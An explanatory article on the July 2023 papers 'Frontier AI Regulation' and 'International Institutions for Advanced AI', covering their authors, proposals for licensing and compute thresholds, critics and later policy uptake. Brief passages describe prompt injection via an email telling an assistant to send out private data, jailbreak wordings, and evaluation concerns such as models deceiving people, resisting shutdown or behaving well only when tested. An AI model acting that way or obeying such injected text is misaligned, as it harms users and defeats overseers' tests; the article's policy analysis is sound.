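# Google DeepMind's AI Governance Papers of July 2023: Frontier AI Regulation and International Institutions for Advanced AI

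## Who wrote the two papers, and why they appeared in July 2023

In July 2023, researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published two papers, four days apart, on how governments should handle the most capable AI models. Staff at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, co-wrote both. "Frontier AI Regulation" covers rules that a single country might set for the companies that build such models, and "International Institutions for Advanced AI" covers bodies that many countries might set up together.

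In *Frontier AI Regulation* (the regulation paper), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discuss national rules for "frontier AI", by which they mean highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples of such capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The paper appeared on 6 July and was last revised that November. They did not think the models on the market in 2023 could do such things, but they thought the next generation might, and that regulators would be prudent to assume so. They propose safety standards, reporting duties and means of enforcement, possibly including licences.

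Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) followed on 10 July with *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (the institutions paper). They list eight tasks that might need to be done internationally, from paying for safety research to controlling inputs such as computer chips, and sort them into four model organisations: an expert commission, a standards body, a partnership to widen access to AI and a joint research project. They assess whether each organisation would work, and say they do not claim that their grouping is the most promising.

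### The basic terms

A foundation model is one that a developer trains on a broad body of data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. The standard example is the large language model behind ChatGPT. Its developers train it to guess the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous quantity of text, and it can then translate, summarise, answer questions and write code. Systems built for a single task, such as recommending videos, composing music or finding toxic molecules, do not count. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately leave out programs that find toxic molecules, even though they are dangerous, because whoever builds one intends or at least foresees the harm, and more targeted law can deal with that.

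Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, or parameters, to improve its predictions. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The total arithmetic involved is the model's training compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per weight for every token of text. A model with 500 billion weights and 33 trillion tokens of training text would therefore need 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.3 × 10¹³), or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that figure as a possible threshold above which rules would apply, and estimate that the computing alone would cost around $100 million or more. In 2023 it was perhaps more compute than any developer had used to train a model.

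Running a finished model is vastly cheaper than training it, which is why the weights matter so much to policymakers. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can refuse a customer, change the model or withdraw it. Once the weights are online, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train it further, and nobody can withdraw it. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight. The 2023 authors write "open-source" instead, and Anderljung and colleagues also apply that term to releases whose licence restricts what users may do, which many programmers would not call open source.

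### Whose papers they are

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* has eleven authors, three of whom worked at DeepMind: Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe. Ho, the lead author, was on DeepMind's team for the strategy and governance of artificial general intelligence, according to the byline of Ho's (2023) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Dafoe had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The others held university posts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in Montréal and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in Toronto. Hadfield also did contract work for OpenAI.

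DeepMind presented the paper as its own. Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, introduced it on the company's blog on 11 July as "our latest paper", written with collaborators. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *DeepMind: Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, did not mention the collaborators.

The regulation paper has 24 authors, and GovAI and OpenAI did most of the organising. The credits on OpenAI's website list Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI for writing, research, convening and setting the paper's direction. Barnhart, the economist Anton Korinek and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, are listed for editing, convening, detailed input and direction. Ho is one of the other eighteen authors, who include Microsoft's Eric Horvitz and two lawyers from the firm Akin Gump.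 Each of the eighteen may have given detailed feedback or taken part in a workshop on a draft. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where Anderljung also had a post, published its own page for *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) on the same day as OpenAI.

Because the group is so large, Anderljung and colleagues add a disclaimer that an author does not necessarily endorse every claim, and that authorship does not imply any endorsement by the author's employer. The disclaimer also reflects actual disagreements among them, which they go on to report, including one over how to define frontier AI. The institutions paper has no such notice.

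So "DeepMind's papers" is a fair label for the institutions paper but only loosely fits the regulation paper, which is more closely tied to GovAI and OpenAI. Two of the regulation paper's 24 authors were from DeepMind, and neither is credited with the main writing. Three others were OpenAI employees, and two were OpenAI contractors.

The label matters because the companies' interests might have shaped the text. A licensing rule would fall on the companies whose staff helped propose it, but it might also shut out their competitors. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager raise this point in their summary for GovAI's website, which is also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*. They name Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as employers of co-authors, accept that readers will suspect a bias toward industry, and write, "This suspicion is healthy." The disclaimer does not remove the problem, but it does mean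 that nobody can read the proposals as commitments by DeepMind or OpenAI.

### From GPT-4 to the summit announcement

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March 2023. A group of AI experts responded with an open letter asking OpenAI and other companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*). In early May, the White House hosted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other technology companies.

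Licensing moved from specialist discussion into the news on 16 May, when Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed licensing and testing requirements that would apply before a company released a model, according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. Cheddar reported that the licensing agency could be American or global and would be able to revoke licences. Altman cited the UN's nuclear agency as a precedent, while Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, compared the regulator he wanted to the US Food and Drug Administration. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by saying that AI companies should have to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Four other senators,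 from both parties, backed the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed. She testified that AI should be regulated "at the point of risk" (Associated Press, 2023), with rules for particular uses and none for the technology itself. Anderljung and colleagues answered this position seven weeks later in the regulation paper. They argue that rules for hospitals, banks or police forces are worth having but would miss some of the worst cases, because a general-purpose model can have a dangerous ability that its developer has not noticed, and a criminal outside any regulated sector may find it. In the footnote that introduces licensing, they cite the May hearing, a similar call from Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, and two opinion polls. One poll, from January 2022, found 52 percent support for a regulator that would approve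 certain AI systems in advance.

Less than a week after the hearing, Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short piece on OpenAI's website arguing that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. Ho and colleagues cite it among several proposals for such a body, including one by Rumman Chowdhury, who then became their co-author.

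At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio. Ho and colleagues cite both the statement and a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of AI doomsday as evidence that experts disagree, which is why they want an expert commission. On 7 June Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the country would host a global summit on AI safety later in the year.

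The timing of the July papers was probably, at least in part, a reaction to all this. The events of the spring gave the researchers an audience for questions they were already working on. Ho and colleagues thank the participants of a seminar in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, for discussing early work. Leung helped run a workshop on testing models for dangerous capabilities in February 2023, a month before GPT-4 came out.

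### What the authors took from "Model evaluation for extreme risks"

The February workshop contributed to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper published in late May about how to tell whether a model is dangerous before releasing it. The regulation paper relies heavily on it. The May paper really was a DeepMind project, since ten of its 21 authors worked there, including the first two. Seven of the 21 later co-wrote the regulation paper, and three co-wrote the institutions paper. Ho is the only person who co-wrote all three papers.

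Shevlane and colleagues wanted two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and they list nine abilities to look for, including finding and exploiting software flaws, deceiving people, helping to acquire weapons, and spreading copies of itself. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully, for example by resisting a shutdown. Their working rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were sufficient to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misused it or that it was misaligned. By "extreme" they meant harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shevlane (2023) explained the scheme for a general audience in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, published on DeepMind's blog on 25 May.

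Much of this reappears in Frontier AI Regulation, published in July. Anderljung and colleagues base their risk assessments on the same two kinds of test, with "controllability" in place of alignment, and refer readers to the May paper for a longer treatment. They also repeat its objection to the draft EU AI Act, then under negotiation, which classified AI by the setting where people use it, although a sufficiently capable model may be a threat even in a setting that looks harmless. The May paper had already called for outside auditors. It also contained an early version of the licensing idea, since Shevlane and colleagues remarked that a mature system of governance could require a regulator's or auditor's approval before a risky training run. But most of their advice was for developers, with four brief suggestions for policymakers at the end, which Anderljung and colleagues developed into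 a regulatory system.

The definition of "frontier" changed between the May and July papers. In May, Shevlane and colleagues loosely defined a frontier model as one that roughly matches or beats the most capable existing models and also differs from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. A new model with an unusual architecture and top-level performance would qualify even if it turned out to be harmless. In July, Anderljung and colleagues instead defined frontier AI by the possibility of severe harm. This ties the rules to the harm they are meant to prevent, but a regulator has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Some co-authors preferred a definition closer to the May one for this reason.

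The regulation paper also inherits the weaknesses of model evaluation, which Shevlane and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient. Testers cannot think of every way a model could cause harm, a model that can tell it is being tested might behave well only during the test, and a good result may create false confidence. The practice was also very new. One of the few examples Shevlane and colleagues could give was a test for self-copying that ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, had run on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Anderljung and colleagues concede that evaluation methods are at an early stage. This is a large concession, because a licence based on an unreliable test would give little assurance that a model is safe.

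### National rules and international bodies

Altman had left open whether his proposed licensing agency should be American or global. Each of the July papers takes up one side of that question. "Frontier AI Regulation" focuses mainly on the United States, though Anderljung and colleagues hope that other countries can adapt its ideas. They list international cooperation among the matters still to be worked out. In their conclusion they suggest that the US or Britain could lead and that allies could build a common regime over time. In a footnote they say this might involve a standards organisation, trade agreements, or a bargain like those states have struck over nuclear technology, in which leading countries subsidise access for others in return for help in controlling its spread.

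Ho and colleagues start roughly where that footnote stops. They cite the regulation paper for the safety measures developers should follow, and ask how those measures could be adopted internationally. They argue that national regulation may fail even in a country that regulates well, because people can use models from abroad and because accidents and misuse spread across borders. Governments may also hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind rivals. Anderljung and colleagues partly answer this by noting that if the rules cover every model available in a large market, a company gains little by moving its offices elsewhere. This addresses firms that want American or European customers, but not a criminal in one country who uses a model from another.

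The two papers differ in purpose as well as in geographic scope. The regulation paper is about public safety. Ho and colleagues also discuss safety, but they give nearly as much space to poorer countries that may never get much use out of advanced AI, a subject the regulation paper barely touches. The national and international proposals overlap in at least one place, because Ho and colleagues would consider having an international body issue licences. Neither paper explains how an international licence would fit with a national one.

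## The rules proposed for developers of frontier AI

"Frontier AI Regulation" counts a foundation model as frontier AI if it could threaten public safety, even if nobody has shown that it does. By a threat, Anderljung and colleagues mean serious physical harm, or disruption of key functions of society on a global scale, through accident or misuse. Their list of dangerous capabilities includes producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each recipient and hacking that could cause a catastrophe.

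The definition of frontier AI includes the word "could" because most of the duties Anderljung and colleagues propose begin before anyone knows what a model can do. A duty to test for dangerous abilities would be useless if it began only after someone had found one. The drawback is that the rules would also cover some models that turn out to be harmless, and Anderljung and colleagues accept that any definition will probably be too broad.

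The definition of frontier AI excludes narrow models, such as programs that find toxic molecules, but a foundation model would still count if someone could fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data) until it threatened public safety in one narrow field.

### Three problems

Anderljung and colleagues base their case for regulation on three problems. A model can have dangerous abilities its developer did not expect, safeguards on a model in public use can fail, and a model's capabilities soon spread to people regulators cannot reach.

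A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but particular skills have sometimes appeared quite suddenly, including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. "Frontier AI Regulation" therefore argues that a developer may be able to forecast how well the next model will predict text without knowing what abilities it will have.

In the spring of 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that these leaps are a "mirage" created by how researchers score the models. For example, suppose a model is adding numbers whose sum has five digits, and gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, its score is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. That looks like a leap, although the model's accuracy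 on each digit rose in even steps.

Anderljung and colleagues reply in an appendix that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, since people care whether a self-driving car crashes and whether a sum is right. They add that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure will predict the result that matters. A wrong answer could be scored, for example, by how close it is to the right number or by how few mistaken steps it contains. Their reply seems right for a regulator, who has to decide before the jump and isn't helped by finding a smooth curve beneath it afterwards. Researchers may still learn which curves to watch, and Anderljung and colleagues want more work on that.

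Developers can miss a model's abilities even when those abilities don't appear in sudden jumps. A foundation model can attempt far more tasks than anyone could test, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For instance, they discovered that a model solves problems better when told to reason step by step. Fine-tuning and access to tools such as search engines can also add abilities to a model that has already passed its tests.

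Safeguards also fail because people attack them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and users look for wordings that get around the refusal. An attacker can also hide commands in text the model will read, such as an email that looks harmless to its recipient but contains instructions for an AI assistant to send out private data. Even a model that follows its developer's instructions perfectly cannot always distinguish good uses from bad, because writing advertising copy and writing propaganda take much the same skill. With open-weight models, users can remove the safeguards entirely, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. Critics of the paper dispute little of this. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, goes further and compares a model to a computer or a pen, which nobody can guarantee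 will never cause harm.

Anderljung and colleagues had only a handful of examples of proliferation, which they say are not necessarily typical. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, about seven months later but did not announce it for another year. Meta shared the weights of its model LLaMA with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT that did not match the original's abilities. Because these cases mix independent invention, leaks and copying, they do not give a single rate of proliferation. As a rule of thumb, Anderljung and colleagues say that others commonly reproduce or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years.

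There are now better measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In December 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on a common index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months in early 2026. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, gives a lag of about three months for October 2025.

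The gap is wider in hacking. Barry estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI in October 2026. Britain's AI safety institute had found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor. All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public tests with private ones, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though poor service from the firms that host open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

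Even doubled, a general lag of three or four months is shorter than the one to two years that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind. The premise that capabilities proliferate has held up well, but they may spread too quickly for the rules based on that premise to work. If a licensing agency blocks a dangerous closed model and a developer abroad releases the weights of an equally capable one six months later, the licence has delayed access to those capabilities by six months. The top model on Raschka's list is Chinese, and no American agency could have required its developer to get permission before releasing it in China.

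### From voluntary standards to licences

The proposed regime has three parts. Anderljung and colleagues begin with standards because a regulator in 2023 would have had little to enforce. They want governments to bring together AI researchers, ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives to write safety standards and keep revising them. Companies would try practices voluntarily, standards bodies would adopt the ones that worked, and legislators could eventually make them binding. Governments could speed this up by paying for research on testing and by requiring that the AI systems they buy be tested.

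The next part is visibility, meaning that regulators should know who is building what. Companies could disclose information voluntarily at first and later under a legal duty, much as American companies have had to file financial reports since 1934. Regulators could also audit developers, directly or through outside firms, and protect whistleblowers. Information about the most advanced models would be worth stealing, so Anderljung and colleagues advise regulators to collect only what they need and share it with few people. They think governments could start on both standards and visibility immediately.

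"Frontier AI Regulation" describes three levels of pressure to comply. The lightest is self-regulation, in which companies earn voluntary certificates that they meet the standards. Anderljung and colleagues expect this to be useful but insufficient. Under a stricter system, a supervisory authority would respond to violations by publishing the offenders' names, fining them and, in very bad cases, barring them from the market. The third level is licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission before going ahead.

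The licence could apply to deployment, as with a new medicine, or to development as well. Anderljung and colleagues see reasons to cover development, because thieves can take a model before its release, a company may use it internally for months, and some models may never go on sale. To get a development licence, a company might have to show that it can protect the weights from theft and has assessed the risks before starting a training run. There are a few precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

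Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest activities, where the evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might be too burdensome. They also warned that a government that acts too early may lock in bad rules, and that a regulator without enough technical staff will depend on the companies it is supposed to oversee.

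The comparison with medicines has its own problems. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step. This gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and to behave well towards an agency whose approval they will need again. But it works for medicines partly because the product is a definite molecule, regulators can follow the trials, and doctors know most of the ways a drug can go wrong, such as damage to the liver. With frontier AI, it is hard even to say what the product is, the possible harms are too uncertain to assign probabilities to, and several organisations may share the work. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out licensing, and think that better tests and experience with lighter rules could remove some of the obstacles.

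### What developers would have to do

Anderljung and colleagues propose four safety standards as a start:

- Developers should assess a model's risks, using tests of its dangerous capabilities and of how reliably people can control it.
- They should let outside experts examine the model, with enough time and access to do so properly.
- They should decide whether and how to release it according to the risk they have found.
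- They should keep watching after release, perhaps repeating a lighter assessment every three months, and tighten the safeguards if the risk has grown.

The proposed rules are most developed for the decision to release a model. Anderljung and colleagues sort models into four levels of risk and illustrate each level with an AI with some knowledge of biology.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
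|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology and some high-school ones | Release it with no extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific literature as well as a human, but cannot produce new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor use closely, for perhaps 12 months |
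| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that can help create vaccines but, without strong safeguards, would also predict which pathogens could escape the immunity vaccines give | Check who the customers are, limit fine-tuning, forbid some uses and monitor strictly |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a new pathogen able to cause a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture by itself | Withhold it, guard it against theft and consider deleting it |

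An ability counts as dangerous only if the model makes harm significantly more likely than it would be without the model. A chatbot that repeats information available in any library would therefore not receive a higher risk rating. A developer should also consider society's defences, so the same model could become less risky as those defences improve.

If the vaccine assistant's weights were public, nobody could check customers or limit fine-tuning, so under the scheme a model at its risk level would have to stay closed. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good but think it may be prudent to hold back potentially dangerous models until developers can show that release is safe.

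These rules depend on assigning each model to the right level, which was difficult with the immature tests of 2023. Anderljung and colleagues partly address this by including a level for uncertain cases. They would also like developers to avoid large jumps in capability. For example, a standard might limit how much more compute a developer could use for a new model than for the largest model already known to be safe.

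### Which models the rules would cover

Anderljung and colleagues tentatively suggest a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, with a blanket exemption for models below it. They use compute because a company needs to know whether the rules apply before training, when it can calculate how much compute it will use but cannot yet measure the model's capabilities. Any developer that can pay for that much compute could probably also afford to comply.

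The threshold's main weakness is that algorithms improve, so the same compute yields a more capable model each year. Models below a fixed threshold therefore become steadily more likely to be dangerous. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and it scores 126 on the group's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than a quarter as much, and scores 148. About eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5 on the same index. Kimi K2.5 may be safe, but the exemption would have covered it, since the threshold is 17 times its training compute.

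Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by a formula based on how well new models do on standard tests, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. To cover Kimi K2.5 two and a half years after the paper came out, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have had to halve every seven to eight months. A threshold that low would also cover smaller and poorer developers, whom the exemption was meant to spare.

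Even a falling threshold would leave another gap, because someone could release a model just below it and someone else could then train the model past it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some minimal conditions on releasing the weights of models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold. In 2023 this would have meant rules for models that cost far less to train than the most expensive ones.

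### The arguments over licensing

Jeremy Howard, whom Anderljung and colleagues thank for feedback, published a long attack on the proposals on 10 July, four days after the paper. His main objection is that they would concentrate power. He argues that if regulators let the public use strong models only through restricted services, the few companies that build the models will keep the full versions for themselves, use them to build still better models, and pull further ahead. In his view, everyone else who wants such power will try to steal the weights or get a job with access to them. He adds that the licensing board, which would decide who may build the technology, might become the most powerful group in the world.

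Howard would regulate the use of AI rather than its development. Howard argues that a model only calculates numbers and cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. The law should therefore hold people liable for harmful applications, require them to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and directly protect equipment such as DNA printers. Howard would also keep powerful models open so that security experts and biologists around the world could use them for defence.

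The weakest part of Howard's argument is the idea that development cannot be harmful. A company that trains a dangerous model and stores it carelessly puts people at risk even if it never uses the model, just as a laboratory does if it stores a virus carelessly. Liability also works poorly against terrorists, or for damage too large for anyone to pay. The argument about power is harder to answer. Howard assumed that the leading companies would pull away from everyone else, and the fact that open-weight models were only a short way behind in 2026 counts against that. But a licensing system that stopped open releases could widen the gap.

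Anderljung and colleagues warn that licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, that governments could abuse their control over AI, and that a regulator which relies on industry for its expertise may end up serving industry. They suggest limiting regulatory capture through a waiting period before former regulators can work for the companies they regulated, rotation of staff and advice from independent experts. To limit the concentration of power, they suggest subsidies to help smaller firms comply, action against abuses of market dominance and wide access to low-risk models. These measures are sensible but only sketched, and the paper does not even settle which agency would hold the regulatory power.

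Jess Whittlestone, one of the lead authors, went a little further in *Paper launch*, a Centre for Long-Term Resilience post published the same day as the paper. Whittlestone thought some form of licensing would probably be necessary, but wanted developers to remain liable for some harms even when they had met every condition of the licence, because compliance might otherwise turn into box-ticking.

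Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case against licensing in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They group licences with export controls and bans on open weights as "nonproliferation", and argue that such policies cannot last because the knowledge needed to build strong models is already widespread, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals will ignore licences. They also argue that a society that relies on keeping the technology scarce will be badly prepared when the weights leak. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from attacks and accidents, for example by screening for dangerous materials and getting defensive tools to the people who maintain software.

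Narayanan and Kapoor agree with parts of "Frontier AI Regulation". They too favour transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, which cover much of what the paper means by visibility. "Frontier AI Regulation", for its part, calls for DNA-synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The two sides disagree mainly about licences and open weights, because they differ on how bad the worst case is. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, if such a thing is possible, but they doubt that it is and worry more about people with ordinary bad motives.

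Events in late 2026 have tested their belief that automated bug-finding favours defenders. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written after a month of serious software flaws, Lambert (2026) described a rush to patch the internet that was straining emergency responders, and took the strain as a sign that the system was working. Epoch AI's experiment suggests that attackers using an open-weight model can strike before a fix reaches users, though defenders may well come out ahead in the end.

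Other readers thought the proposals far too weak. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI governance, was glad that the paper existed but complained that it was half-hearted about licensing and did not call for government oversight of training runs or compute. Stein-Perlman particularly objected to reserving the harshest penalties for companies that repeatedly release harmful models and ignore explicit instructions, because those penalties would come too late if a single release could kill everyone.

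Two co-authors, Justin Bullock and Markus Anderljung, replied, each speaking only for himself. Bullock said that the licensing section does allow for oversight of development, and that no regulator can ensure perfect compliance. He explained that the paper was meant to find steps that people from companies, universities and nonprofits could all accept. Anderljung agreed that a broad coalition had been the main aim and that this tends to produce weaker recommendations, but he thought the trade-off worthwhile. His own view was closer to the critic's. He favoured requiring government approval before deployment and ideally before especially risky training runs, with cloud companies checking that customers who buy very large amounts of compute hold a licence.

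## What summits, companies and lawmakers adopted from the proposed rules

Large AI developers now publish safety frameworks, California and New York have laws on "frontier" models, and in June 2026 the US government made a company withdraw two of its models. Each of these resembles a proposal in "Frontier AI Regulation", but that is weak evidence of the paper's influence, because Altman, DeepMind's own evaluation researchers and many others were making similar proposals in the same months. The evidence would be stronger if an official text cited the paper or repeated its wording, or if its authors had gone to work for the government concerned.

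The clearest citation is in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide for AI companies published five days before Britain's summit on AI safety. A footnote cites the paper to support the claim that some training data can make a model's dangerous capabilities worse. The officials also thank GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where Whittlestone worked, for contributing. They define dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause significant harm "due to intentional misuse or accident", and the paper has almost the same phrase. So British officials had read the paper, but they cite it in only one footnote, on a side issue.

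The Taskforce offers stronger evidence. In September 2023 the UK government renamed its £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The team's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), gives the risks at the frontier as the reason. According to UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023), the government defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models whose dangerous capabilities could be "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". This definition matches, word for word, the one Anderljung, Schuett and Trager had given on GovAI's website in July.

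Some of the authors also went into government or helped write its rules. Jade Leung left OpenAI for Britain's new AI safety institute, became its chief technology officer, and in 2025 became the prime minister's adviser on AI as well. Tantum Collins worked on AI policy at the White House under President Biden. Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of one of the expert groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. His role had the most direct connection to regulation of the three, since the code sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their legal duties. These positions gave all three a chance to pass on their ideas, but don't show that governments adopted them.

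### How "frontier AI" reached Bletchley

Anderljung and Korinek, two of the lead authors, wrote in January 2024 that *Frontier AI Regulation* had introduced the term "frontier" AI models. But a 2023 blog post on the phrase's history, Making Science Public's *Frontier AI*, traces it to 2018, when *China Daily* reported a Chinese minister's plans for research on "frontier AI-related science issues". In those early uses, "frontier" simply meant advanced. The paper tied the word to danger, but most people who adopted it in 2023 left out that part of the meaning.

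On 21 July, fifteen days after the paper appeared, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) points out that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models, meaning models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that a new model would have to surpass. Commitments that mentioned particular models therefore did not cover anything the companies were already selling. The commitments do not refer to the paper, which had very little time to influence a text that seven companies had to agree on.

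Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to work on safety tests and share good practice (Google, *Frontier Model Forum*). The Forum defined frontier models as large models that can do a wide variety of tasks and are more capable than "the most advanced existing models" (IAPP, *After White House announcement, top tech companies form AI partnership*). Three of its four founders employed co-authors of the regulation paper. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be…*, thought the Forum might be the first true AI lobby.

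The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. About 150 people attended, and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. For the summit, the British government replaced the Taskforce's definition. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models of the day.

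This definition depends on how a model compares with its rivals, not on whether it might be dangerous. It is close to the alternative that some of the paper's authors preferred because an official could apply it without first judging a model's danger. But a dangerous model would stop being "frontier" once better ones overtook it, even though it was no safer. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that a definition based on risk has the opposite fault, because over time it covers models far behind the best. The British government partly made up for leaving danger out of the definition by including in the summit's scope narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering, which Anderljung and colleagues had left to other laws.

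The summit definition's wording is also closer to the Forum's than to anything in "Frontier AI Regulation". Both definitions refer to models that can perform "a wide variety of tasks" and compare their capabilities with those of the most advanced models. The UK government said it had built on definitions from "various civil society and corporate actors" without naming them. Its main briefing for the summit, *Frontier AI*, uses the same definition. The briefing cites DeepMind's May paper on evaluation but not "Frontier AI Regulation", although Sara Hooker, one of the latter's authors, was on the panel that reviewed the briefing.

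Jack Stilgoe, who studies the governance of science and attended the summit, complained that ministers had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Stilgoe thought the risks under discussion were mostly imaginary and crowded out people's actual hopes and fears about AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, replied that the first proper definition of the term seemed to come from "Frontier AI Regulation", and that most of the paper's authors did not work for OpenAI. That is true, but two of the three people credited with the main writing worked there.

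Other critics agreed with Stilgoe. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, many civil society groups saw the summit's narrow scope as a sign that powerful companies had co-opted AI safety, and most of the groups in London that week met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley. Vice President Kamala Harris suggested in a speech that when a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health plan, that is "existential for him".

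Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the term, but the definitions give the complaint some support. The government moved from a think tank's wording in September to wording very like a trade body's in October. A focus on the next generation of models also suited companies that were selling the current one. On the other hand, the companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their next models before release, which an industry lobby would not normally ask for.

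### Safety standards became company policies

Before the summit, Britain's technology secretary asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, and seven did so on 27 October, including Google DeepMind. In a guide published the same day, the government suggested nine subjects for such policies. The most important was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable and which test results would show that a model had reached it. The company also commits to specific safeguards at each level of risk, and prepares to pause development or release if they are not ready.

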